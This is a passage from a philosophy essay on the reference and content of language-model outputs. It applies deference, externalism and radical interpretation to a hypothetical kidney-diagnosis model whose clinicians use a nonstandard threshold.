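Ostertag's objection combines two problems, and only the second is about models. The first is what made "water" refer to H₂O rather than oxygen. This is a puzzle about human language, and whatever the answer is, people had fixed the word's reference before anyone trained a network, so a model that adopts the word does not have to fix it again. The second problem is what it takes for a model to adopt a word. Mandelkern and Linzen had already left that question open, and Ostertag is right that natural history does not answer it.

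### Words, people and subject matter

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a version of the argument for proper names and terms like "water" but object to extending it further. They argue that nobody can trace "democracy" or "love" back to an object at the start of a causal chain. They also argue that words such as "here" and "us" depend on a speaker with a location and companions, and a language model has neither.

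They also have a deeper objection, which would apply to Luke as well. In their view, people rather than words refer, and people do so by using words as instructions to their own minds. The ant trail and Luke's message have exactly the same shapes, but the reader suspects that Luke meant something by his. They think a language model cannot form the intention to communicate, so neither it nor its words refer.

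Baggio and Murphy recognize an awkward consequence of this. If "Peano" refers to nobody when a model writes it, then "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only under a reader's interpretation, and nobody can check a model's biography of Peano against the facts in the ordinary way. They therefore suggest that a model's output can be about whatever it would be about if a person had written it, even though the model doesn't refer to anything. On this proposal, a model's summary of physics papers about electrons is also about electrons.

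That may be enough for a summary of physics papers, but it is too coarse for the kidney sentence. The sentence is about this woman and kidney disease under both the wider community's concept (A) and the training community's (B). To know whether it is true, a reader also needs to know which threshold it uses. The natural way to extend the proposal is to give the output the truth conditions a person's sentence would have, but this is the same as the default.

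### Whether meaning needs an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the default is false even for names. Their main example uses the ambiguous word "bat". Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in the window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see what it is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though the other interpretation was more natural for her listeners.

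They then argue more generally that something about the speaker has to select the convention that gives a word its meaning. In British English a "boot" can be the luggage space of a car, and in Canadian English it is footwear. The sounds themselves don't belong to either convention, or to any of the countless others that people might have adopted. An implicit intention is enough to select one, even without a conscious decision. Sita has such an intention if her thought about the mammal explains why she says "bat".

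They argue that language models have nothing of the kind. Before a network processes text, software assigns a number to each token, which is often a fragment with no meaning of its own. The string "bat" gets the same number, and so the same vector (the list of numbers the network uses to represent it), whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same type of network could also process images or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its numbers stand for words.

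The point about "bat" is true only of the network's initial vector for the word. Each later layer adjusts a word's vector to fit the words around it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on an earlier model, BERT, whose adjusted vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense. They use this to answer a reviewer who asked whether "kiwi", in "Kim won't eat the kiwi", is the fruit or the bird. Even without looking inside the model, a reader can usually tell from the neighbouring sentences.

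This removes one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons but does not refute their conclusion, because an internal difference that matches the two senses of "bat" does not amount to an intention to communicate one of them. Their argument also depends on the judgment that Sita spoke falsely. Someone who thinks she accidentally said something true about sports equipment, while believing something false about a mammal, can hold that the public circumstances determine what her words mean and that her intention determines only what she believes.

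If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people who read a model's output pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, and so give it *ersatz* meaning. A reader should then choose the interpretation she can expect to learn the most from, so the meaning of the kidney sentence would depend on who is reading it. An ordinary user, who knows nothing about the training text, can only use the public definition. A developer who knows that the clinicians set the threshold at 45 would learn something true by reading the sentence their way.

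### Using a word that already exists

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that much of this debate starts from the wrong theory. Most discussions of language models apply theories of what gives mental states their content, rather than theories of what gives words their content. Grindrod proposes to ask only what it takes to use a word of a language that other people have already established, and he tries two answers.

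The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice from its *consumers*. Producers can recognise the bearer of the name and add what they find out to the information that goes with it. Consumers store and use that information without any contact with the bearer. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but can use it as fully as his students could. Grindrod argues that language models are only ever consumers. They store much of the information that goes with names, and they depend on human producers to keep the names referring to their bearers.

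The other answer is Ruth Millikan's. People keep reproducing a word because its effects are useful to speakers and hearers, and a new use has its meaning because it belongs to that line of reproduction, whatever is in the speaker's mind. The ants' trail that spells "Peano" does not belong to that line, because the word's usefulness has nothing to do with why the ants walked where they did. Grindrod judges that the output of a crude program that picks each word from the one before it does not belong either. A large language model, however, has analysed where and why people use a word in such depth that the word's function helps to explain why it appears in the output.

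Both theories need adjustment to fit language models. Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in the naming practice, and Grindrod drops that requirement. He admits that in Millikan's theory the word's function plays a rather different explanatory role for a model than for a person. He also leaves open how a model's "that" can refer without an intention or a pointing gesture. Still, this approach seems the best defence of the default, because it assumes the least about the model. It also suits words whose meaning comes from a definition rather than from a sample of a substance.

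### New sentences and new names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) builds on a comparison between a language model and a photocopier, which also has no intentions but produces meaningful copies. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word has *basic* meaning, which only an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word in a later printing of her book has *derivative* meaning, which comes from her original use. Nobody has to supervise the copying, so if a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare.

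Language models mostly write new sentences, though, so a source for each word is not enough to give a sentence meaning. If a program drew words at random from a library and produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a meaningless fluke. But a program that swaps the names in existing sentences reliably keeps their structure, so if it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false and therefore meaningful, even if nobody has written it before.

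Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve a similar property, which they call *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible if somebody could understand it by the conventions of the language. Their rough test is to imagine changing the training text: models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with another variation. Suppose that everyone had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights and the same outputs, so they conclude that the model must be responding to statistical patterns rather than to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from an English* book as from an English one, and the copies of the English* book would still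 be in English*. Derivative meaning depends on where the words came from, so the copying process does not have to detect it.

Names that a model invents are a harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for the person, and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training text used it for him. In a second version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes them. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

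Perhaps people supply the reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider the raters who gave feedback during training, but suspect that a model without such feedback would do the task almost as well. They also consider the developer's intentions, which also bear on whose concepts count. The user may have intended the name to refer to whoever fitted the description, but a random process could have generated the same prompt. They consider the reader the most promising source. But if it were enough that a reader could usefully interpret the output, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain", and who croaked only on nights before rainy days, would be speaking English.

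The problem disappears if the model has intentions of its own, because it can then introduce a name as people do, by intending it to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least on the interpretationist view that a system has whatever attitudes explain its behaviour well. They also have some sympathy for the more cautious view that a model's ordinary words have derivative meaning and its new names have none. Either way, the default covers only words that the model took from people. If the kidney model started to write about "Starlight nephropathy", the term would have no public meaning.

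### What the inherited word leaves open

Inheritance only partly accounts for reference, even for old words. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that the words in a model's training text carry a history of reference, but finds an account based on that history too thin. The history may connect "Paris" with the French capital, but it does not describe how a model connects the Louvre with that city, treats "Paris, Texas" as a different place, or can write about the 2015 attacks without drifting into tourism.

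Rhee calls what is missing a *referential profile*, the organised set of distinctions, inferences, corrections and ways of continuing that keeps someone's use of a word directed at one thing. People's profiles differ. One person thinks of the Eiffel Tower when she hears "Paris" and another of a childhood trip, but they can still talk about the same city because each accepts correction from the other. A model's profile, if it has one, comes entirely from the traces that such exchanges leave in text.

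Two models could thus inherit the same word with the same public meaning but apply it differently. One might count a filtration rate of 52 in an old woman as a mild case of chronic kidney disease, while the other might not count it as a case. Although their sentences would be in the same language, their beliefs might not involve the same concept.

### From the sentence to the belief

Most of the arguments so far are about words. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, noting that a speaker and her word can refer to different things. Grindrod goes further. He thinks that a model's sentences can be meaningful even though its core training does not connect its internal states to the world in the way they would need to have content. So if the default succeeds, it shows what "this patient does not have chronic kidney disease" means, but not that the model believes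 it, just as the words of the tourist in Lisbon did not show that her belief was about the Pacific.

We can infer the model's belief from its sentence only if the model has a belief about the patient, which the previous step was meant to check, and that belief produces the sentence. Even people who reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion can use their account of Sita, whose words express her thought because the thought explains why she said them. If the kidney model wrote the same sentence about every patient over 65 out of verbal habit, the sentence would not express whatever it had concluded from this woman's record.

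Finally, the concept in the belief must have the same content as the phrase in the sentence. Deference to other speakers would be one way to ensure this. Luke got the name "Peano" from other people and uses it as they do, so his thought is about Peano even though his information fits Gödel. If the model likewise uses "chronic kidney disease" for whatever the medical community uses it for, its belief has the phrase's public meaning.

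Without deference, the model's concept needs content of its own that happens to match the word's public meaning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long, indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. According to Grindrod, they suggest that human feedback on whether answers are true can provide this selection. He finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should determine whether a state has content.

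Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that feedback might leave a model unchanged because it was already as good as it could be. The models before and after feedback would then be identical, but only one could refer. That would trouble an externalist less than Søgaard supposes, since externalists already accept that two people with identical brains can have beliefs about different things.

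In the kidney case, this second way could give the belief a content that differs from the public meaning. The raters rewarded answers that set the threshold at 45 for older patients. If training selected an internal state for the information it carries, that information was arguably whether the patient has the disease by the 45 standard. The sentence could then be false in its public meaning even though the belief behind it, which uses the training community's concept, was true.

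### What the default gives in the kidney case

The model cannot point to anyone, but the user has just entered one woman's record, so "this patient" refers to her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves set aside cases in which an output takes its meaning from the user's prompt, and this is clearly such a case.

Nothing in the conversation indicates that "chronic kidney disease" has a definition other than the guideline's, which uses a threshold of 60. By default, the sentence therefore has the wider medical community's meaning (A), and it is false. If the model's belief has the same content, the model is mistaken about the patient.

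The support for this reading comes more from Grindrod's argument than from Mandelkern and Linzen's. The history of the word "water" leads back to a liquid, whereas a committee wrote the definition of chronic kidney disease and could rewrite it. Ostertag's puzzle also has a practical version here. Every older patient with a filtration rate below 45 also has one below 60, so the patients whom the clinicians in the training data diagnosed fit both concepts, just as every sample of water contains oxygen. Only the cases they declined to diagnose, such as a steady rate of 52 with no other sign of damage, distinguish the two concepts.

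The simplest reason to leave the default is that the conversation supplies another meaning, as when the user asks for age-adapted criteria or the model's answer specifies them. The readers may also share a narrower convention. An English driver can expect people at home, but not in Toronto, to understand "boot" as the back of her car. Similarly, a model sold only to clinics that use 45 has readers who share that convention. If the profession were evenly divided, there would be no single public meaning to use as the default. A model might also depart from the public meaning so regularly that it no longer made sense to call each departure a mistake, and its own use of the words would then deserve a closer look.

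The most pressing reason to doubt the public reading in this case is that the model's words may keep the meaning they had in its sources, as a photocopy's do. A British car manual copied in Toronto still uses "boot" for the luggage space, whatever Canadians take the word to mean. The kidney model took "chronic kidney disease" from clinicians who set the threshold at 45 for patients over 65. If they meant something different by the term from the rest of the profession, and the model is more like the copier than the driver, then its sentence has their meaning (B) and is true.

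## Deciding whose concepts count: the wider community, the experts in the training text or the developer

The kidney model may resemble a photocopier, which passes on whatever its source meant, or a driver in Toronto, who has to use words that people there will understand. To decide which, we need an account of how other people can determine what a speaker means. The main account in philosophy rests on *deference*, which means using a word with the meaning that others, usually experts, give it and accepting their correction. It grew out of thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge in the 1970s, all about human beings.

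### Elms, aluminium and water

Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was the same, a common tree that loses its leaves. Yet his word "elm" applied only to elms, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. His ideas therefore cannot explain why the two words had different meanings.

Putnam argued that people divide the work of meaning as they divide other work. Someone who wears a gold ring needs the word "gold", but can leave it to experts to test whether the ring is gold. He compared such words to a steamship, which, unlike a hammer, takes many people to operate.

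In one version of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example, molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is on Earth. People there make their pans from molybdenum, and they have switched the names of the two metals. When a cook on Twin Earth who knows no metallurgy says "aluminium", he refers to molybdenum, even though he could be in exactly the same state of mind as his double on Earth, who refers to aluminium. A metallurgist on either planet could easily tell the two metals apart.

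The version about water does not depend on experts, since nobody on either planet in 1750 could have told H₂O from XYZ. People teach the word by pointing to samples, and the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of those samples, even if science takes another fifty years to discover what that liquid is.

What a speaker means by "water" depends on their surroundings, while what they mean by "elm" depends on other people. "Chronic kidney disease" is more like "elm" because people chose the threshold that defines it.

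### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) used a three-step argument involving a medical term to show that the community can fix the content of thoughts as well as words.

A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom of it. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

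Now imagine that his life had gone exactly the same way, including the words he heard and the pains he felt, until he reported his fear to the doctor. The only difference is that physicians, dictionary writers and informed laymen in his community also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, and their standard use covers the ailment in his thigh.

In the last step, Burge interprets the man's beliefs in the second life. Nobody in that community means arthritis by "arthritis", and it is hard to see how the man could have picked up the concept of arthritis elsewhere. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has a different belief, which could well be true, although nothing inside him is different than in the first life.

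Many philosophers rejected this conclusion at first, but few still denied it by the early twenty-first century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. When the doctor corrected him, the man changed his mind instead of replying that he was using the word in his own way. This counts against the natural objection that he had a private notion covering both joints and thighs, and was wrong only about which word to use for it. If that were so, the doctor would not have contradicted anything he believed about his thigh.

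The argument seems to require that the patient understands the word incompletely, belongs to a community that has a standard for it, and is ready to accept correction. McKinsey, retelling the story, describes him as deferring to the doctor's linguistic authority. The correction need not happen, though. Burge remarks that even if the man had dropped dead as soon as he reported his fear, the contents of his thoughts in the two lives would still have differed.

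### Whether a language model defers

The kidney model may not have the first of these features. Clinicians who reject the threshold of 60 presumably argue against it in print, so the training text probably states the official definition many times. If the model learned that definition and still applies 45, it is more like the clinicians than Burge's patient, because showing them the guideline would not correct them.

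Community membership was already the weak step in Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, and Millière and Buckner warn against making membership trivially easy. Putnam required speakers to have certain intentions, such as intending to refer to the same kind of stuff as others do with the word. Chemistry then determines what counts as the same liquid, and biology determines what counts as the same species. Whether a language model can have such intentions is controversial.

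Millière and Buckner also doubt that models have stable communicative intentions, because a prompt can turn a model from a bird scientist into a conspiracy theorist who claims that birds are robots. This is a good reason to doubt that the model has settled opinions about birds, but a weaker one to doubt that its words have a settled meaning, since the claim that birds are robots is absurd only if "birds" still means birds.

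Readiness to accept correction is harder to judge. Millière and Buckner report a suggestion by the philosopher Patrick Butlin that a model defers just by adjusting its use of words to the patterns of human usage in its training data. If so, every language model defers to whoever wrote its training text. Burge's patient, by contrast, picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading but accepts correction from a doctor. If he had learned the word from an aunt who thought arthritis could strike anywhere, the doctor would still have been right to correct him. The people who teach us a word can be different from the people who set the standard for its use. In the kidney case, the teachers use the training community's concept (B), but the wider community (A) sets the standard.

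Whether a model defers to medical experts depends mainly on how it is disposed to respond to correction. Most corrections are lost when a conversation ends and don't change the model's weights, but a patient who dies suddenly never learns from the doctor either. The model's response must also be selective, because a model that abandons the official definition as soon as any user objects isn't deferring to medicine.

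Some philosophers think having a concept consists in being answerable to the standard that goes with it, which doesn't require deference. A bathroom scale is wrong if it disagrees with the official kilogram, however the factory set it, even though a scale can't defer to anyone. A product sold for diagnosis is likewise answerable to medicine's standard. This gives some support to Candidate A even for a model with no intentions, although it may only show what *we* should measure the model's answers against.

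### The people who wrote, rated and read the answers

In the invented case, the whole training community uses the same threshold, but a real community includes authors, raters and instruction writers who have never met and may use the same word differently.

The experts have the most obvious claim, because the model learned the word from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which a source determines what a speaker says. Sita overhears that "a bat is stuck in the window" but doesn't know whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. When she later says "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", her report has whatever meaning the first speaker intended. But Sita is openly reporting a remark, whereas the kidney model is making a new claim about a woman none of the experts ever discussed, so its sentence doesn't repeat anything they said.

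The raters come closer to the model's own use of the term because they judged its answers, and so could approve or reject how it applied the term to a particular patient. This is a good argument for counting the raters' concepts when specialists grade individual diagnoses. It is weaker when raters reward an answer for being clear or polite, since such ratings provide little information about where a disease begins. Raters also belong to the wider community. A rater who misremembers the guideline and approves a wrong diagnosis has made a mistake, and would probably admit it, so it would be odd if her mistake gave the model a new concept.

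The wider community has a claim because the word belongs to it, and its journals and guidelines keep the word's meaning stable. That claim is weaker in the kidney case because the community influenced the model only through dissenters. Any doctor could have corrected Burge's patient, but everyone who shaped this model would have told it that 45 was right.

Users matter because a model that advises the public has no other audience, and a speaker normally tries to use words as her hearers will understand them. But if a user mistakenly thinks "inflammable" means fireproof, a model's warning that a sofa is inflammable does not become a false reassurance. The relevant convention is therefore the one users share with others, and for most users of medical advice that is the wider community's.

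### Models trained on old books

For some language models, the people who wrote the training text belong to a different community from today's users. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They list several other such models, including Talkie-1930, with text up to 1930, and Ranke-4B, a family of models whose text ends at dates between 1913 and 1946.

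In 1913 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. If TypewriterLM outputs that an observatory should hire three computers, the sentence is surely about people, as it would have been in the books it was trained on, even if a modern user first thinks of machines. This is close to the best case for interpreting a model's output by the concepts of the people who wrote its training text.

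Luo and colleagues argue that ordinary posttraining brings modern usage back into a model trained on old text, because people or models of today write the questions and answers. Removing anachronistic facts does not prevent this, since the modern habits are in the language itself. They therefore built each answer from a passage in the old sources, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Even then, Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, and people checked them for modern knowledge. Raters and question writers can thus shift a model's usage away from that of the people who wrote its training text, as they could in the kidney case.

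The resulting models differ from modern ones. TypewriterLM and other historical models gave lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, while a modern model's probabilities stayed comparatively flat. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, Talkie-1930 did best in every category when researchers scored the probabilities that models gave to possible answers. These results concern facts and style, though, and a model could get both right while meaning something else by a word.

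The case for letting the training text's authors decide what the model's words mean is also less clear-cut than it looks. The developers of TypewriterLM wanted it to preserve the semantic patterns of the period, and scholars who use it want the same. Authors, developers and users therefore all favour the meanings of 1913, so we cannot tell whose concepts determine the content. If a company sold the same model as an up-to-date reference book and hid the date of its sources, far fewer people would defend its sentences as true in the English of 1913.

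Large modern models have the opposite problem, because their training text contains usage from many periods. On *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 and Talkie's instruction-tuned version scored 22.6 when the models had to write their own answers. A modern model that can answer like someone from 1900 has no single community of authors from which to inherit its meanings, so the conversation has to determine which community's meanings apply.

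### The developer's say

A developer chooses the text, hires the raters, writes the instructions and decides what the product is for. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that this purpose gives a model's sentences their meaning. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display of 70.3°F can be true because its makers designed it to show the temperature. An automatic email from a bank to "Samuel" refers to the customer who filled in the form, even if his son shares his name and inbox, and even though no employee was thinking of either man when the program sent it. In the same way, a language model's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers, and the output of a network with identical weights that came about by accident would mean nothing.

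This explains how outputs could have meaning without anyone intending each one, but it does less to settle which meaning they have. The essay describes the designers' success both as producing true answers to people's questions and as producing a system that applies words as the training texts do. These descriptions agree for most words but conflict for the kidney model, because a user who asks about chronic kidney disease is asking about the public concept (A), while the texts used the clinicians' concept (B).

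*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) gives a more detailed theory of how training could determine content. Its example is Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage after an AI system, SmartCredit, rates her as a high risk. The bank can show her a diagram of the network with its roughly 150,000 connections, but nothing in the diagram explains why the output is about credit risk. Cappelen and Dever think the diagram is the wrong place to look. They compare it to a banknote, whose value depends on what people do with it and can't be explained by examining its threads under a microscope.

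Externalist theories designed for people do not fit SmartCredit either. It never pointed to anything and named it "high risk", and it does not intend to use the term as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose that its training plays a similar role. People labelled old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and an algorithm adjusted the network until its outputs matched the labels. This training *anchors* the output to the property of being high risk.

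The labels don't settle which property that is. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of past borrowers and mistakenly marks as high risk three who repaid their loans. The output means "high risk" if it stands for what Pat intended to mark, but "high risk, or one of these three people" if it stands for what the cases with that label actually have in common.

The content attributed to the network could even depend on the formula used to score its errors. Suppose a borrower is in fact a high risk, and the network lowers the probability it assigns to this from 1% to 0.1%. The penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, a common formula, but by half under log loss, another common one. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit is often confident and wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin. On a theory that ties content to the simplest property on which the network scores well,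 the content might then be "high risk" under one formula and "bitcoin speculator, or otherwise high risk" under the other.

Pat's case carries over to the kidney model. The clinicians labelled older patients with a steady rate of 52 as free of the disease, so their labels track the property with the threshold at 45 (B). If they meant the disease as the profession defines it and had the number wrong, their intention favours A, and those labels are errors like Pat's. If they meant to apply their own definition, their intention also favours B.

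Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing, among theories of this kind, the one that gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's advice about ersatz meaning, this criterion favours B for a reader who knows about the threshold of 45, but it yields no single answer when other readers do not know about it.

A developer can also define a term in the model's instructions, for example by writing that for anyone over 65, "chronic kidney disease" requires a filtration rate below 45 or another sign of damage. No author or rater can be this explicit, which is the best argument for letting whoever writes the instructions determine the content of the model's stated beliefs. But users rarely see the instructions, and a food company cannot make "sugar-free" true of its biscuits by adopting a private definition of sugar. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who give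 speakers' intentions a large role in meaning, agree that a speaker cannot make a word mean whatever she chooses if she has no reason to think her audience will understand. This objection doesn't apply if the model gives its definition along with its answer.

Real developers mostly don't redefine ordinary words. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic says that it generally intends the ordinary meaning of words such as "good" and "ethical", whatever that is. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has a section of definitions, but they are for technical terms such as "user" and "developer". Both policies concern the words in the documents, and a model might still use the same words differently. Even so, a medical developer who adopted Anthropic's policy for clinical terms would intend the public meaning (A), whatever threshold its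 raters had used.

### When experts disagree

Putnam's division of labour works well when the experts agree. If half of all nephrologists used a cutoff of 60 and the other half 45, deferring to "the experts" would not pick out either concept. The sentence about the 72-year-old might then be neither true nor false, but the same sentence about a man with a filtration rate of 20 would still be false.

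In the real dispute, KDIGO has published a definition, and both sides know what it is. A speaker can defer to KDIGO's procedure for settling the definition even while individual doctors argue about its result.

Mixed training text raises a similar problem. If the content of the model's sentence depended on how many texts used a term in each way, adding dissenting papers to the training data could turn a false statement into a true one, which would be strange. Gareth Evans, whose theory of names Cappelen and Dever adapt, thought that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, and that dominance depends on more than quantity. If this idea were extended to medical terms, a guideline that thousands of papers treat as the definition could outweigh a larger number of passages that use the word loosely.

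A small group can give a word its own meaning. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, so "oxygen is a metal" is true in an astronomy seminar but false in a chemistry lesson. Nobody thinks astronomers are confused, because they teach this usage, correct one another by it, and know that other people use the word differently. A group whose members had all made the same mistake would not know that their usage was unusual, and they would be embarrassed to discover the usual definition.

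The same test applies to the clinicians who trained the kidney model. If they picked up 45 from an out-of-date lecture and would revise their diagnoses on reading the guideline, then, like Burge's patient, they had the wider community's concept all along. In that case, the "training community's concept" is a shared error, and a model that takes its meaning from the clinicians gets Candidate A through them. B is a separate candidate only if the clinicians know about 60 and deliberately use a different definition among themselves.

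Even then, the specialist meaning applies only in some contexts. An astronomer who writes for a newspaper doesn't call oxygen a metal without explaining the term, and if she did, readers could fairly complain that she had told them something false.

### When the community changes

Definitions also change after a model is trained. In 1997 the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting blood sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes from 140 milligrams per decilitre to 126. A model trained only on earlier text could today output "this patient does not have diabetes" about someone with a reading of 130.

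A case note from 1996 with the same words and the same reading was correct by the definition of its time, and the change of definition a year later did not make it false. But if a doctor who had been asleep since 1996 said the same thing this morning, she would be wrong, or at least out of date, and we would expect her to accept the new definition. A model in everyday medical use seems closer to the doctor, because each answer is a new use of the word, about a patient waiting for treatment now. If historians consulted the same model to learn how doctors used to talk, its answer would be more like the case note.

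In the "slow switching" examples from the literature on Burge, someone moves to Twin Earth without realising it. On her first day she says "water" and still refers to H₂O, because that is the liquid she has always talked about. After many years of drinking XYZ and discussing it with her neighbours, her word has plausibly come to refer to XYZ, although she has noticed no change. Cappelen and Dever retell a more realistic example from Evans. A boy nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Decades later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip and call him that. At first they say false things about the boy who left. Over time most of what they associate with the name comes from the newcomer, and "Turnip" becomes a name for him.

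Suppose the developer moves the kidney model from clinics that use 45 to a public health website. By analogy, the model should go on meaning what it meant before until it has built up enough history with its new users. But a model with fixed weights builds up no such history, since every conversation starts from the same state. Its meaning therefore wouldn't change slowly. It could stay with the old clinics for good or, if the conversation fixes the meaning, change as soon as a conversation with a new user begins.

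A model can change gradually if the developer keeps training it on new cases. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after its original training, until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It might have become better than its makers at detecting cancer, found a more useful medical category that only overlaps with cancer, or drifted to some meaningless pattern in blood chemistry. They doubt that we can use any simple rule about the detector's history to determine whether its outputs are still about cancer, and they suspect that many such questions will have no answer until people settle on a way of talking about these systems.

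The influence also runs from models to people. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites one estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and another that about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases was model-assisted by late that year. If the meaning of words depends on how a community uses them, as Putnam and Burge held, language models that help write this much of the community's text could change what its words mean.

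Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish a regular pattern of use from a norm. They hold that a model's wording, however often the model repeats it, becomes part of a norm only when people and institutions adopt it and keep using it. If a model wrote thousands of letters saying that older patients with a filtration rate of 52 do not have chronic kidney disease, the letters would at first be wrong by the public standard. If doctors then stopped correcting them, and registries, textbooks and finally the guideline adopted the same usage, the model's sentence would become true in its public meaning without any change to the model.

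Cappelen and Dever even suggest that artificial systems could join the experts who determine what words mean. That would undermine the use of deference here. If doctors settled borderline cases by asking a model, and we took the model to mean what doctors mean because it deferred to them, neither would provide a standard for the other.

### When the kidney model's sentence has the public meaning

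The 72-year-old's result is most clearly false, as A implies, if the model advises the general public, gives no definition, and would treat the guideline as a correction. It is also false if the training clinicians simply got the definition wrong, because they would then have passed on the public concept. The case for calling it false is stronger still if the developer intends medical terms in their ordinary sense.

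As B implies, the sentence is most clearly true if the clinicians knowingly use their own definition and the model answers colleagues who share it. The same holds for other readers if the model states the definition in its answer. In both cases the model may know about the threshold of 60, as long as its readers can tell which definition it is using, just as an astronomer's audience must when the astronomer talks about metals.

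The case as the example first described it falls between these. The clinicians reject the official threshold and deliberately use 45, the developer publishes no definition, and an ordinary user types in the record. The words she reads have their public meaning by default, so the sentence is false. What the model believes is less clear. Theories that base content on the history of the model's concept favour B, because everyone who shaped the concept used 45, while theories that base it on the standard the model is answerable to favour A, because the model is now giving medical advice to the public. Burge's argument would decide the matter in favour of A if the model were disposed to defer to the wider profession, but this model may know the profession's definition and still apply its own.

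## Choosing the content that best fits the model's use of the words

Suppose the developer has considered everyone who might set the standard for the kidney model's words and still cannot tell whether its belief involves the threshold of 60 or 45. The developer can also look at which patients the model applies "chronic kidney disease" to and what it concludes from the diagnosis. According to one family of philosophical theories, a belief has whatever content makes the best sense of such a pattern of use. The best known of these theories began as accounts of how to understand a stranger.

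### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language or opinions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a speaker who says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. The interpreter can tell that he takes the sentence to be true, but she has to work out both what it means and what he believes about the weather. If she knew either one, she could infer the other. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is for her to assume that the speaker is rational and has beliefs much like her own. Since it is raining near him, he probably believes that it is raining, and his sentence probably means that. She then checks this guess against other sentences he says on other days.

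Charity does not always favour one interpretation. Davidson considered a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or she may mean blue and be wrong about their colour. Davidson held that no fact decides between these interpretations, and that an interpreter may use either consistently, just as one can measure temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade. The same choice arises when the kidney model denies that a woman with a filtration rate of 52 has the disease. It may have the training community's concept (B) and a true belief, or the wider community's concept (A) and a false belief about where the disease begins.

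Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more information. He asked what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him, including his brain and his history. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts could settle the other facts at all, not to offer a practical method, and he proposed six constraints on the answer. The last column applies them to the kidney model.

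| Constraint | What it requires | What it rules out in the kidney case |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training | Errors that nothing in the model's training would explain |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | A belief that the woman has the disease, if the model leaves it off the letter to her doctor |
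| Truthfulness | He and his usual partners in conversation try to speak truly in his language, and expect this of each other | A private code that no user could rely on |
| Generativity | The meanings follow from finite rules, preferably simple ones | A concept that consists of a list of patients |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes | A belief that contradicts the model's answers, unless it has a reason to deceive |
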